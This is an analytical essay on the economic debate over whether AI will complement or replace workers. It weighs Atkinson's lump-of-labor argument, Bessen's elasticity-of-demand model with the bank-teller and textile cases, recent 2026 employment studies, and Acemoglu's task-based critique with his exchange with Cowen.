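# Market-optimist economists on why AI will complement workers rather than replace them

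## The claim, its holders and the lump-of-labor argument

Market-optimists are economists and policy writers who expect markets to find work for people whose tasks artificial intelligence (AI) takes over. They hold that AI will change most jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment. The claim is about the total number of jobs, so it allows for a lot of disruption in particular occupations. One market-optimist, Robert Atkinson, asked readers of *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won't kill jobs* to imagine the number of US university professors falling from 1.7 million to perhaps 500,000 as students moved to online courses.

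A task is one activity within a job, such as checking a claim form or calming an angry customer. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. Economists use "displacement" for both the transfer of a task to a machine and the job loss that may follow. AI substitutes for workers when it does the work in their place, and complements them when it makes their labor more valuable. Software that drafts letters can do both, displacing a typist and making the lawyer who signs the letters more productive.

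### Who holds the view

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues that automation can increase employment in the industry that adopts it. When a machine makes a product cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers, as he argues happened with bank tellers after the cash machine. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

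Atkinson looks at spending in the rest of the economy. In 2006 he founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, and he led it for 20 years. ITIF's profile, *Robert D. Atkinson*, now lists him as a senior fellow. He wants governments to speed up AI adoption, and his writing on jobs is partly a case against slowing it down.

Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok are economists at George Mason University who write the blog *Marginal Revolution*. Cowen stresses that bottlenecks, slow or scarce steps such as regulation and human judgment, limit how much AI can speed up a whole process. He also stresses the new tasks for people that a technology makes possible or necessary. Tabarrok stresses that a society made richer by growth can take part of its gains as leisure, so that people work fewer hours without losing their jobs.

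These routes can fail separately. If customers do not want more insurance at a lower price, Bessen's mechanism will not work in that industry, but Atkinson's could still work elsewhere.

One critic, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that automation by itself brings shared prosperity. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia objects from the opposite side, asking what happens to workers if AI can do all work.

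### The lump-of-labor argument

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Atkinson (2025) accuses "AI job-doomers" of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that the economy has a fixed amount of work, so work done by a machine is permanently lost to people. The British economist David Schloss named the idea in 1891, when he wrote about workmen who held back their effort so there would be enough work to go round.

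The fear of unemployment tends to return with each wave of machinery. Atkinson (2023) gave several examples in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI. Calvin Coolidge's labor secretary asked in the 1920s whether automatic machinery would leave "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment." John F. Kennedy worried in 1962 about keeping full employment while automation replaced men, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson told leaders in the 1980s to give up on full employment. Atkinson also checked a 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that put 47 percent of US employment at risk. He describes insurance underwriters as the most endangered occupation on their list, yet their number grew by 16.4 percent from 2013 to the end of 2021.

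Past false alarms are only weak evidence about a technology that may differ from earlier ones, so the mechanism matters more than the record. ITIF (2013) described it in almost the same words Atkinson still uses. When a firm automates a task, its costs fall, and the savings reach people as lower prices, higher wages or higher profits. People spend this money, which creates work for others, a few of them in new occupations such as "content creator assistant" and most in old ones such as personal trainer. Atkinson calls these the second-order effects that pessimists forget.

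Atkinson argues that competition stops owners from keeping all the gains. If employers could pay ten cents an hour and charge outrageous prices, he says, they would already be doing it. His argument is weaker in markets where a few firms dominate.

Atkinson gives the example of an insurance company that automates claims processing and cuts its workforce by 10 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has 1,000 employees who cost $60,000 each. Dismissing 100 of them saves $6 million a year, leaving aside the price of the software. Competition forces the company to pass on $4 million to its million customers, so each pays $4 less. The remaining staff get $1 million in raises, and shareholders keep the last $1 million. If everyone spends the gain on restaurant meals, gym sessions and house repairs, and if $60,000 of such spending supports one job, the $6 million supports 100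 jobs. The company still processes every claim, and the economy also gains the output of 100 workers elsewhere.

This calculation leaves out the 100 dismissed clerks, who have $6 million less to spend and whose spending used to support jobs too. At first, then, spending in the rest of the economy has shifted from some people to others without growing. For the clerks to find work, total demand has to rise to match what the economy can now produce. Lower prices help, since each dollar buys more. For the rest, Atkinson relies on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which in his account ensures full employment outside recessions "even if AI is automating tasks." That is a reasonable assumption about an ordinary decade in the United States, but it means the argument depends on a competent central bank as well as competition between firms.

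### Where the replacement jobs appeared

ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which Atkinson co-wrote, tests the argument against US census data from 1850 to 2015. The researchers compared the mix of occupations from decade to decade and coded each occupation by whether technology had probably caused its growth or decline. They found no decade in which technology directly created more jobs than it eliminated. From 2010 to 2015, it created about 6 jobs for every 10 it eliminated, the best ratio since the 1950s.

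This finding, which Atkinson reports, is awkward for anyone who expects new industries to absorb displaced workers, but his own argument does not depend on that. Growth in existing occupations more than filled the gap. Productivity raised people's purchasing power, and they bought more of what they were already buying. The exact ratio depends on the researchers' judgment about what caused each rise and fall, but the broader pattern does not. By Atkinson's figures, US output per hour has risen about sevenfold since 1900, and unemployment is no higher than it was then.

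The study also records how slowly some displacement happened. The United States had 497 elevator operators in 1870 and 114,473 in 1950. Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the occupation took another 70 years to disappear.

The number of teachers, by contrast, grew by 1.5 million, or 39 percent, between 1980 and 2015, while each teacher still taught a class of about 30. Axios wrote in *Why it's dangerous to fear the robot revolution* that the wealth society saved on movie projectionists supports many more teachers. According to the study, occupations usually grow where it is hard to raise productivity. Much of the past growth in jobs came in work that machines could not speed up, so the pattern will repeat with AI only if enough such work remains.

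### What the argument leaves open

The lump-of-labor argument shows that a machine taking over some work doesn't by itself mean there is less work for people. But Atkinson's own conclusion also requires further premises.

One assumption is that people, not more machines, will do the new work. In the insurance example, the savings went to restaurants, gyms and repairs, where people do most of the work. If the customers had spent their $4 on another automated service, hardly anyone would have gained a job from it. Atkinson says that Americans would still want more even at an average income of $600,000 a year. He is probably right, but wanting more goods doesn't necessarily mean wanting more human labor. He therefore lists work that he thinks AI cannot do, including daycare, policing, plumbing and stonemasonry, and he doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially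 all the work that people can do, will come soon, if ever. His argument thus depends partly on a forecast about the limits of AI, and his list of those limits has already changed once. In the 2017 Axios interview he said AI would not be able to write a complex legal brief, but by 2025 he was citing the drafting of legal briefs as an example of what AI does well.

The argument also doesn't establish what workers will earn. A clerk who earned $60,000 may find new work at $35,000, and a count of jobs would not show the difference. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply once the mechanized loom spread. Nearly everyone else benefited from cheaper cloth. Tawil also describes a modern shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one overseer. This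 example alone is weak evidence against Atkinson, because it covers only one shop and he expects the new jobs to appear elsewhere. Tawil's stronger point is that the people who lose their jobs may be badly placed to take the new ones.

Atkinson expects change to be gradual. If the United States is "really lucky," he writes, AI might lift its productivity growth from around 1.5 percent a year to 3 percent. He still wants better unemployment insurance and training for those AI hurts, and he points out that in 2015 the United States ranked 33rd of 34 countries in spending on such programs as a share of GDP.

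Atkinson is less worried about the scale of the losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), Atkinson answers that such a loss over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labor-market churn. The comparison is useful for scale, but it makes his case look stronger than it is. In normal churn, most people who leave a job can look for another of the same kind, whereas under Amodei's forecast half of those entry-level jobs would be gone, and the people looking for them would mostly be new graduates.

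### Two wagers

Atkinson has twice offered to bet money on his view. In December 2015, in The Christian Science Monitor's *How certain are you that robots won't create as many jobs*, he offered "techno-doomsayers" a bet on ITIF's behalf that the official US unemployment rate would be below 8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. If the rate was 8 percent or higher, ITIF would pay $2,500 to the first person who had accepted the bet. Otherwise, that person would give $2,500 to a charity of ITIF's choice. If the country were in a recession that quarter, the first quarter before the recession began would count instead.

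Atkinson was right by any sensible reading, although the figure that was to decide the bet, the unemployment rate for the fourth quarter of 2025, does not exist. A government shutdown prevented the household survey in October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained in its report for December 2025, *The Employment Situation* (2026), that it could not produce reliable fourth-quarter estimates with a third of the data missing. It did publish rates of 4.5 percent for November and 4.4 percent for December. October's rate would have had to be about 15 percent to bring the average to 8, and September's was 4.4.

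His success is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment within ten years. It is much weaker evidence about AI, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, seven years into the bet. Slow adoption would have produced the same result as Atkinson's spending mechanism. The terms also favored him, because unemployment was about 5 percent when he made the offer and could have risen to 7.9 percent, with roughly 5 million more people out of work, and he would still have won.

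The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but the rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. Hourly wages had grown 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. One economist Rainey quotes took the report as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire. We can't tell from either reading what AI contributed.

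Atkinson made the other offer in September 2025, in ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers*. He bets $100 that America will have more white-collar jobs by September 2027 than it had when he wrote, and he invites the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla in particular to take the bet. He does not define "white-collar," and the official table of occupations has no such category. A natural reading counts managers, professionals, and sales and office workers. The baseline then comes from the September 2025 figures (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), and the latest detailed count comes from the October 2026 edition of *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

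| Employed people, in millions | September 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 31.4 | 32.0 | +0.6 |
| Professional and related | 40.3 | 41.8 | +1.6 |
| Sales and related | 14.1 | 13.9 | −0.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 16.6 | 16.2 | −0.4 |
| All four groups | 102.3 | 103.9 | +1.6 |

Atkinson is ahead by 1.6 million jobs with less than a year to go, but the lead is less certain than it looks. The figures are not seasonally adjusted, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates the population estimates behind them every year, which makes comparisons across a new year less reliable. The lead is also recent. In the Bureau's *Employed and unemployed people by occupation* for March 2026, managers and professionals together numbered 72.0 million, the same as a year earlier.

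Even a clear win for Atkinson would leave much unsettled, because the professional group includes nurses and teachers. Hiring by hospitals and schools could win him the bet while office work shrinks, and office and administrative support has lost 400,000 jobs so far. A loss would not refute his argument either, since it allows white-collar employment to fall as long as the savings create enough jobs for workers such as carpenters and personal trainers.

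The total number of jobs also doesn't show who is getting them. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, sees some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers, and puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint from November 2025 in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent in relative terms, while older workers saw no such change.

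## Bank tellers, cloth and the elasticity of demand

Atkinson expects most replacement jobs to appear elsewhere in the economy, while Bessen asks under what conditions they will appear in the industry that automates. He argues that this depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, so his model predicts heavy job losses in some industries and growth in others.

### How a cheaper product can create jobs

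Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses the example of a textile industry. Suppose new looms raise each weaver's output by a factor A, so that a yard of cloth takes 1/A as much labor. If the mills compete and wages stay the same, the price of a yard also falls to 1/A of its old level. With a constant elasticity of demand, ε, customers then buy A^ε times as much cloth, so employment changes by a factor of A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε − 1).

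If productivity doubles, each yard of cloth takes half the labor and the price halves. With an elasticity of 2, the amount of cloth sold quadruples, so the industry employs twice as many weavers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount sold rises by only 41 percent and employment falls by about 29 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the number of jobs doesn't change. In this model, everything customers spend on cloth goes to weavers' wages, so jobs grow only while total spending on cloth grows.

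The effect on jobs depends a lot on competition. If the mills cut the price by a quarter instead of a half and kept the rest of the savings as profit, an elasticity of 2 would raise sales by 78 percent, and the industry would need 11 percent fewer weavers.

The model also assumes that people still do part of the work. Bessen thinks this is usually true. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

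Bessen explains why elasticity changes over time with an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same material differently for different uses. Almost anyone would pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are worth anything from $0 to $10 a yard, spread evenly, and customers buy for every use worth more than the price. At $8 a yard, cloth is still too expensive for most uses, and a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 4 percent. At $2, people already have cloth for most uses, and the same cut raises sales by a quarter of 1 percent. As productivity pushed the price down from $10, weaving jobs would increase until the price reached $5 and decrease after that. Bessen proves that elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1 as the price drops for several common distributions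 of value, including the bell curve.

### Cloth, steel and cars

US cotton textiles followed this path after the power loom arrived in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, labor productivity in the industry rose nearly thirtyfold and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much work for people. Steel grew in the same way after American mills adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, as did car manufacturing after Henry Ford introduced his assembly line in 1913.

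Employment then fell. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He estimated the elasticity of demand near the start and end of each industry's history. The table uses his formula and those estimates to show how a 10 percent rise in productivity would have changed the number of jobs at each date.

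| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. His curves track employment closely for more than a century, but he fitted them to three industries whose rise and fall he already knew. A curve that starts steep and flattens will fit most products that people eventually have enough of. A forecast about AI requires knowing in advance where a product stands on its curve, which is much harder than fitting a curve to past data.

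Bessen's predictions about AI are conditional. Where many people cannot afford as much of a service as they want, cheaper production should add jobs, and faster progress should add them faster. He suggests that finance and health care may be like this. In markets where people already have enough, faster progress would only speed up job losses. He limits the analysis to ten or twenty years, partly because AI could saturate markets where demand is elastic today. AI could also take over whole occupations, in which case selling more of the product would no longer create work for people. He thought this unlikely in the near term because, he wrote, AI "fails miserably" at many tasks. That judgment predates ChatGPT, so it needs checking again.

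### What happened to bank tellers

The bank teller is Bessen's most widely repeated example. In *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), he writes that the cash machine reduced the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

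Together, these two figures imply that urban banks would have ended up with about 7 percent fewer tellers. Thirteen tellers per branch instead of 20 is 65 percent of the old staff, and 43 percent more branches would have brought the total back up to only 93 percent. Keeping the same number of tellers would have taken 54 percent more branches.

Bessen writes only that the number of teller jobs "did not decrease," and he does not reconcile this with the urban figures. Econlife (2015), an economics blog, gives national totals of 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, a rise of 5 percent, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The years differ from Bessen's, and the national count includes small towns, so both sets of numbers could be right. But according to Conversable Economist (2015), another blog, Bessen collected his data from "an array of scattered sources,"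 so a 5 percent change is weak evidence of growth. It is safer to say that the number of tellers held steady. That would still mean fewer tellers per customer, because the US population grew by about a fifth between 1985 and 2002.

Most of the growth in teller jobs came before 1985, when the country had relatively few cash machines, so it can't have been mainly a response to automation. A University of Michigan account of the cash machine puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Combined with Econlife's figure for 1985, this means that about 200,000 of the 300,000 added jobs came before that year.

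The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the past growth in teller jobs to the expansion of bank branches. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper and partly because of deregulation. Many states had long restricted how many branches a bank could open, but they relaxed these rules from the 1970s onward, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Without any new branches, the drop from 20 tellers per branch to 13 would have cut urban teller jobs by 35 percent. The new branches reduced that loss to about 7 percent, but nobody can tell from these numbers how many of them would have opened even if branches had not become cheaper. The case is therefore weaker evidence for Bessen's mechanism than his cloth figures, where prices and consumption both changed a lot.

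Bessen also argues that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. Handling cash mattered less, and tellers joined what banks called the "relationship banking team," getting to know customers and selling them financial products. The change looks smaller in the Bureau's current description of the job. Tellers may recommend a certificate of deposit or a loan, but they refer interested customers to someone else, and most of their listed duties are still routine transactions and record-keeping. Their median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

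### The bank without a branch

The usual retelling leaves out the later effect of mobile banking. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the writer David Oks (2026) argues that the cash machine automated a task inside the branch, while mobile banking removed the need to visit the branch. He opens with an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them.

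The official count supports Oks. Tellers held 339,200 jobs in 2025, over 40 percent fewer than around 2010, and the Bureau expects the number to fall another 13 percent by 2035. It attributes branch closures to technological change and says that customers who deposit checks by phone visit tellers less often.

But mobile banking is probably only part of the explanation. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) reported 18 percent more branches in 2017 than in 2000, but fewer tellers in 2018 (472,000) than in 2002. So banks were also running each branch with fewer tellers. The Bureau expects this to continue as video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations and better cash machines take over tasks such as issuing debit cards.

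Bessen's framework allows for the decline. He says his simple model ignores close substitutes, and the teller now looks a bit like his telegraph operator, who lost out to another way of sending a message. But this makes the teller story less reassuring. Teller jobs survived the automation of many of their tasks as long as customers still had to come to a branch. Similarly, a law firm might hire more people if AI makes its contracts cheaper to draft, until clients find they can get a contract without a law firm. Knowing which tasks AI can do inside the firm isn't enough to predict whether that will happen.

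### Has AI produced the same response?

A proper test of Bessen's model would track prices, sales and employment in an industry as AI cut its costs. Four studies from 2026 cover part of this. All four look at employment, and one also measures output.

The most encouraging result comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). The researchers combined payment records from Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments, with employment records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. Their sample covers 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The 1,664 heavy adopters, the top third by spending per employee, spent an average of about $34 per employee a month. Over the two years after adoption, their total headcount was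 10.2 percent higher and their entry-level headcount 12 percent higher than the researchers would have expected without it. The other 3,969 adopters, who spent about $3 per employee, showed no significant change.

One objection is that growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. The median heavy adopter had grown by 8.9 percent in the year before it started paying for AI, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never did. To address this, Kharazian and colleagues compare heavy adopters with firms that became heavy adopters later. This accounts for lasting differences between firms that adopt heavily and firms that don't, but not for timing. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire twenty people in the same quarter without the tools causing the hiring. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, the heavy adopters already differed significantly from their comparison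 group. The gains are also statistically significant in only one sector, Information, which includes software and media firms.

The researchers say they don't know what caused the growth. Even if AI did, Bessen's question would remain unanswered, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals without increasing employment in the industry as a whole.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study occupations rather than adopters. They use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or do. They find no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

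Young workers are the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This leaves the exposed group 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. (The 16 percent that Tawil cites comes from an earlier version of the study, which used a different method.) Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work.

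That last pattern points toward AI as a cause, as does the continued widening of the gap long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR also reports similar findings for young workers from other researchers in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they give good reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Accounting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percent to 9.
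- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although by late 2022 they were only back to their earlier position.
- The gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 percent in the ADP sample and 2 percent in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If AI is part of the cause, the study shows a limit of Bessen's model. The model has only one kind of worker, so it uses elasticity to predict how much labor an industry will need, but not which workers it will hire. Cheaper legal research might bring in so many clients that a firm needs more lawyers in total, and the firm might still stop hiring new graduates because AI now does what they used to do.

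The third study, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), analyzed about 117,000 responses from businesses to a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and early 2026. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, and two-thirds of those users said that it helped with tasks without replacing any. Just 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. But firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report a reduction, even though broader use also went with better commercial performance. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the researchers accounted for how many functions used AI and how much the firm had invested in it.

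This seems to conflict with the Ramp result, since both studies concern the firms that use AI most. But Ramp's heavy adopters averaged 27 employees and many were technology firms, whereas the Census survey covers nearly all kinds of employer outside farming. The Census survey also has weaknesses. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted responded, and a firm that already meant to cut costs may have invested in AI for that reason. AI may help small software companies expand while larger firms use it to save on staff.

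Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, address Bessen's question more directly because they measure output as well as jobs. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised output by 7 percent. Employment rose by 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do the task alone, they find that output rose but employment did not change significantly.

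ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* presents the evidence with much more confidence. It says the Ramp study shows that AI adoption "drives employment growth," and on that basis urges Congress to speed up adoption. It leaves out that adopters were already growing faster before they bought AI and that the gains were concentrated in one sector. It also treats the 12 percent rise in entry-level jobs as directly contradicting the claim that AI replaces junior workers, although a few growing firms can hire more graduates while employers as a whole hire fewer.

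ITIF also estimates that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to only 12,700 layoffs. A count of layoffs would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because it doesn't include graduates who were never hired. Atkinson's spending argument doesn't require firms that adopt AI to grow, and in his insurance example the company cuts a tenth of its workforce.

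## The dispute with Acemoglu over automation and new tasks

Even if Atkinson is right that displaced workers find other jobs, they could still end up with a smaller share of what the economy produces. Most of Acemoglu's disagreement with the market-optimists is about this. He argues that automation lowers the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, and that prosperity has been widely shared only when new tasks for people appeared alongside automation. He doesn't predict mass unemployment, and he says he is "100 percent not" against automation.

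### How automation lowers the labor share

Acemoglu treats production as a collection of tasks divided between people and machines. In a hypothetical economy that spends the same amount on each of ten tasks, people do six of them, so workers receive 60 percent of income. If a machine takes over one of the six, workers' share falls to 50 percent, even if everyone it displaces finds work in the remaining five.

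Whether pay rises or falls depends on productivity, because the average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. If the machine raises output per worker from $100 to $110, the wage falls from $60 to $55. If it raises output to $130, the wage rises to $65. The labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent in both cases, so output per worker has to grow by 20 percent to keep the wage at $60.

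If technology also creates two new tasks that only people can do, people do seven tasks out of twelve, and the labor share recovers to 58 percent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that new tasks did the most to offset automation in the twentieth century, when the US labor share rose for eight decades. They cite an estimate that more than 60 percent of workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

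That estimate seems to contradict ITIF's census study, in which most replacement jobs came from existing occupations. Part of the difference is probably classification, since a machinist who programs computer-controlled equipment has a new specialty within an old occupation. New specialties also do not always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but almost anyone could learn them and the pay was low.

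The timing of new work is better evidence for Acemoglu's worry. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of skilled work appeared in factories and offices even as automation there accelerated. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers. Much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree, so little of it suited the displaced workers.

Acemoglu is also known for predicting that AI will add little to productivity. In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he combined other researchers' estimates of which tasks AI would affect with the likely cost savings, and arrived at a total gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. AI has since advanced faster than he assumed. In July 2026 he said he would raise the numbers "a little bit, but not radically," because applications that ordinary firms can use had been slow to appear. Cowen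 expects at least half a percentage point a year, or about 5 percent over a decade. The low estimate gives Acemoglu more reason to worry about wages, because in the ten-task example pay falls when the productivity gain is small.

### The conversation with Cowen

Cowen put the optimists' case to Acemoglu on his podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, in the episode "Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite" (2026). He objected to the claim in Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity." Cowen thinks automation creates that link, and he cited high American wages and everything that has happened since the Industrial Revolution.

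Acemoglu defended a milder position than his sentence had stated. He said automation contributed to the fast wage growth of the 1940s through the 1970s, but other technologies mattered more because they created other work for displaced workers. Cowen asked how often automation had reduced overall real wages in a rich country since the Second World War. Acemoglu named no country and answered that national wage figures can't isolate the effect of automation, because it always arrives together with other changes. That is fair, but it also means the same figures can't show that automation without new tasks would have failed.

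Cowen's main evidence was a French study, *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?* (Barany, Patel and Siegel, 2026). It used administrative data from 1994 to 2019 to test the task framework's prediction that firms that automate more should see larger falls in both routine employment and the labor share. Barany, Patel and Siegel found no support for this prediction, since where routine jobs became a smaller part of a firm's workforce, its labor share showed no related change or even tended to rise. They conclude that automation is not driving the labor share in France, so Cowen described their result accurately. But a decline in the share of routine jobs is only an indirect sign of automation, because a firm can also reduce that share by outsourcing its cleaning or hiring more engineers.

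France may also be a poor guide to the United States. In *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) contrast Europe, where the labor share stabilized, with America, where it fell steeply. But this contrast helps Cowen in another way, because European firms bought robots and software too, so automation alone can't explain why the American share fell so much further.

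Acemoglu, who did not know the French study, replied that several of his own papers and another 20 or 30 by other researchers show automation reducing the labor share in firms and industries. One of these, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), compared 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 with about 55,000 that did not. At the firms with robots, the labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to the others, although hours worked grew by 11 percent and hourly pay by about 1 percent.

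Competitors of the firms that adopted robots lost work. After adding up the gains and losses, the researchers found that robot adoption on the scale they observed was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment. The Ramp study of AI adopters could not rule out that those firms also grew at their rivals' expense. But the 3.2 percent figure excludes any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries, where Atkinson expects to find them. It is also a correlation, and firms with good prospects may have been more likely to buy robots.

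Other French evidence is more mixed. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, studied manufacturing from 1995 to 2017 and found that automation raised employment and left the labor share unchanged. In their June 2022 draft, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, they found that investment in modern equipment did lower labor's share of value added. They count much more than robots, and some of that equipment probably helps workers more than it replaces them. Studies of firms still lean toward Acemoglu on the labor share, though less clearly than he told Cowen.

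On wages, Acemoglu relied on his research with Pascual Restrepo about the industrial robots that American factories installed in the 1990s and 2000s. In the areas with the most robots, pay fell for blue-collar workers such as welders and painters, whose tasks the robots took over. Cowen accepted this for "some tasks." A comparison between areas can miss benefits that reach the whole country through lower prices. A study that Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo cite found that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing employment in the regions that used them but not total employment, which is closer to what Atkinson would predict.

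Cowen then called Acemoglu's definition of automation "funny," since new tasks so often come from the same machines and computers. Acemoglu agreed completely, and said that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers had redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, creating many new tasks that American companies did not. He also agreed that automation can be very valuable where workers are scarce. In recent research, he, Autor and others find that a shortage of young people prompts innovation that raises income per person.

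Cowen and Acemoglu both think that machines take some tasks from people and create others. They disagree about how far the balance is a matter of choice, and whether firms left to themselves will choose well. If new tasks usually come with the machines, as Cowen suggests, slowing automation also slows the creation of new work. Acemoglu's example of the carmakers suggests that firms can get different results from similar robots. He didn't say whether the American companies lost anything by their choice. If they didn't, competition gives them no reason to change.

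### Pro-worker AI and ITIF's reply

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
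| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood-oxygen meter that lets a technician do a test that once needed a lab and a doctor or nurse | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks that need people with new skills | Up | Up |

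They call only technologies that create new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker," because they argue that expertise earns a high wage only if it is scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both direct traffic for safety, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days. An AI tool that let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain an airliner would therefore lower mechanics' pay, even if airlines hired more of them.

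Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to produce too little pro-worker AI. A firm may automate the work of well-paid staff to capture part of their pay, even when this makes the firm less productive overall. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and the field treats AGI as its highest goal. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They admit they have no authoritative estimates and rely on anecdotes for the claim that much of today's AI effort goes into automation. The Census Bureau survey suggests otherwise, since two-thirds of the firms using AI said it helped with tasks without replacing any. But the survey covers how firms use AI, and developers may have different aims.

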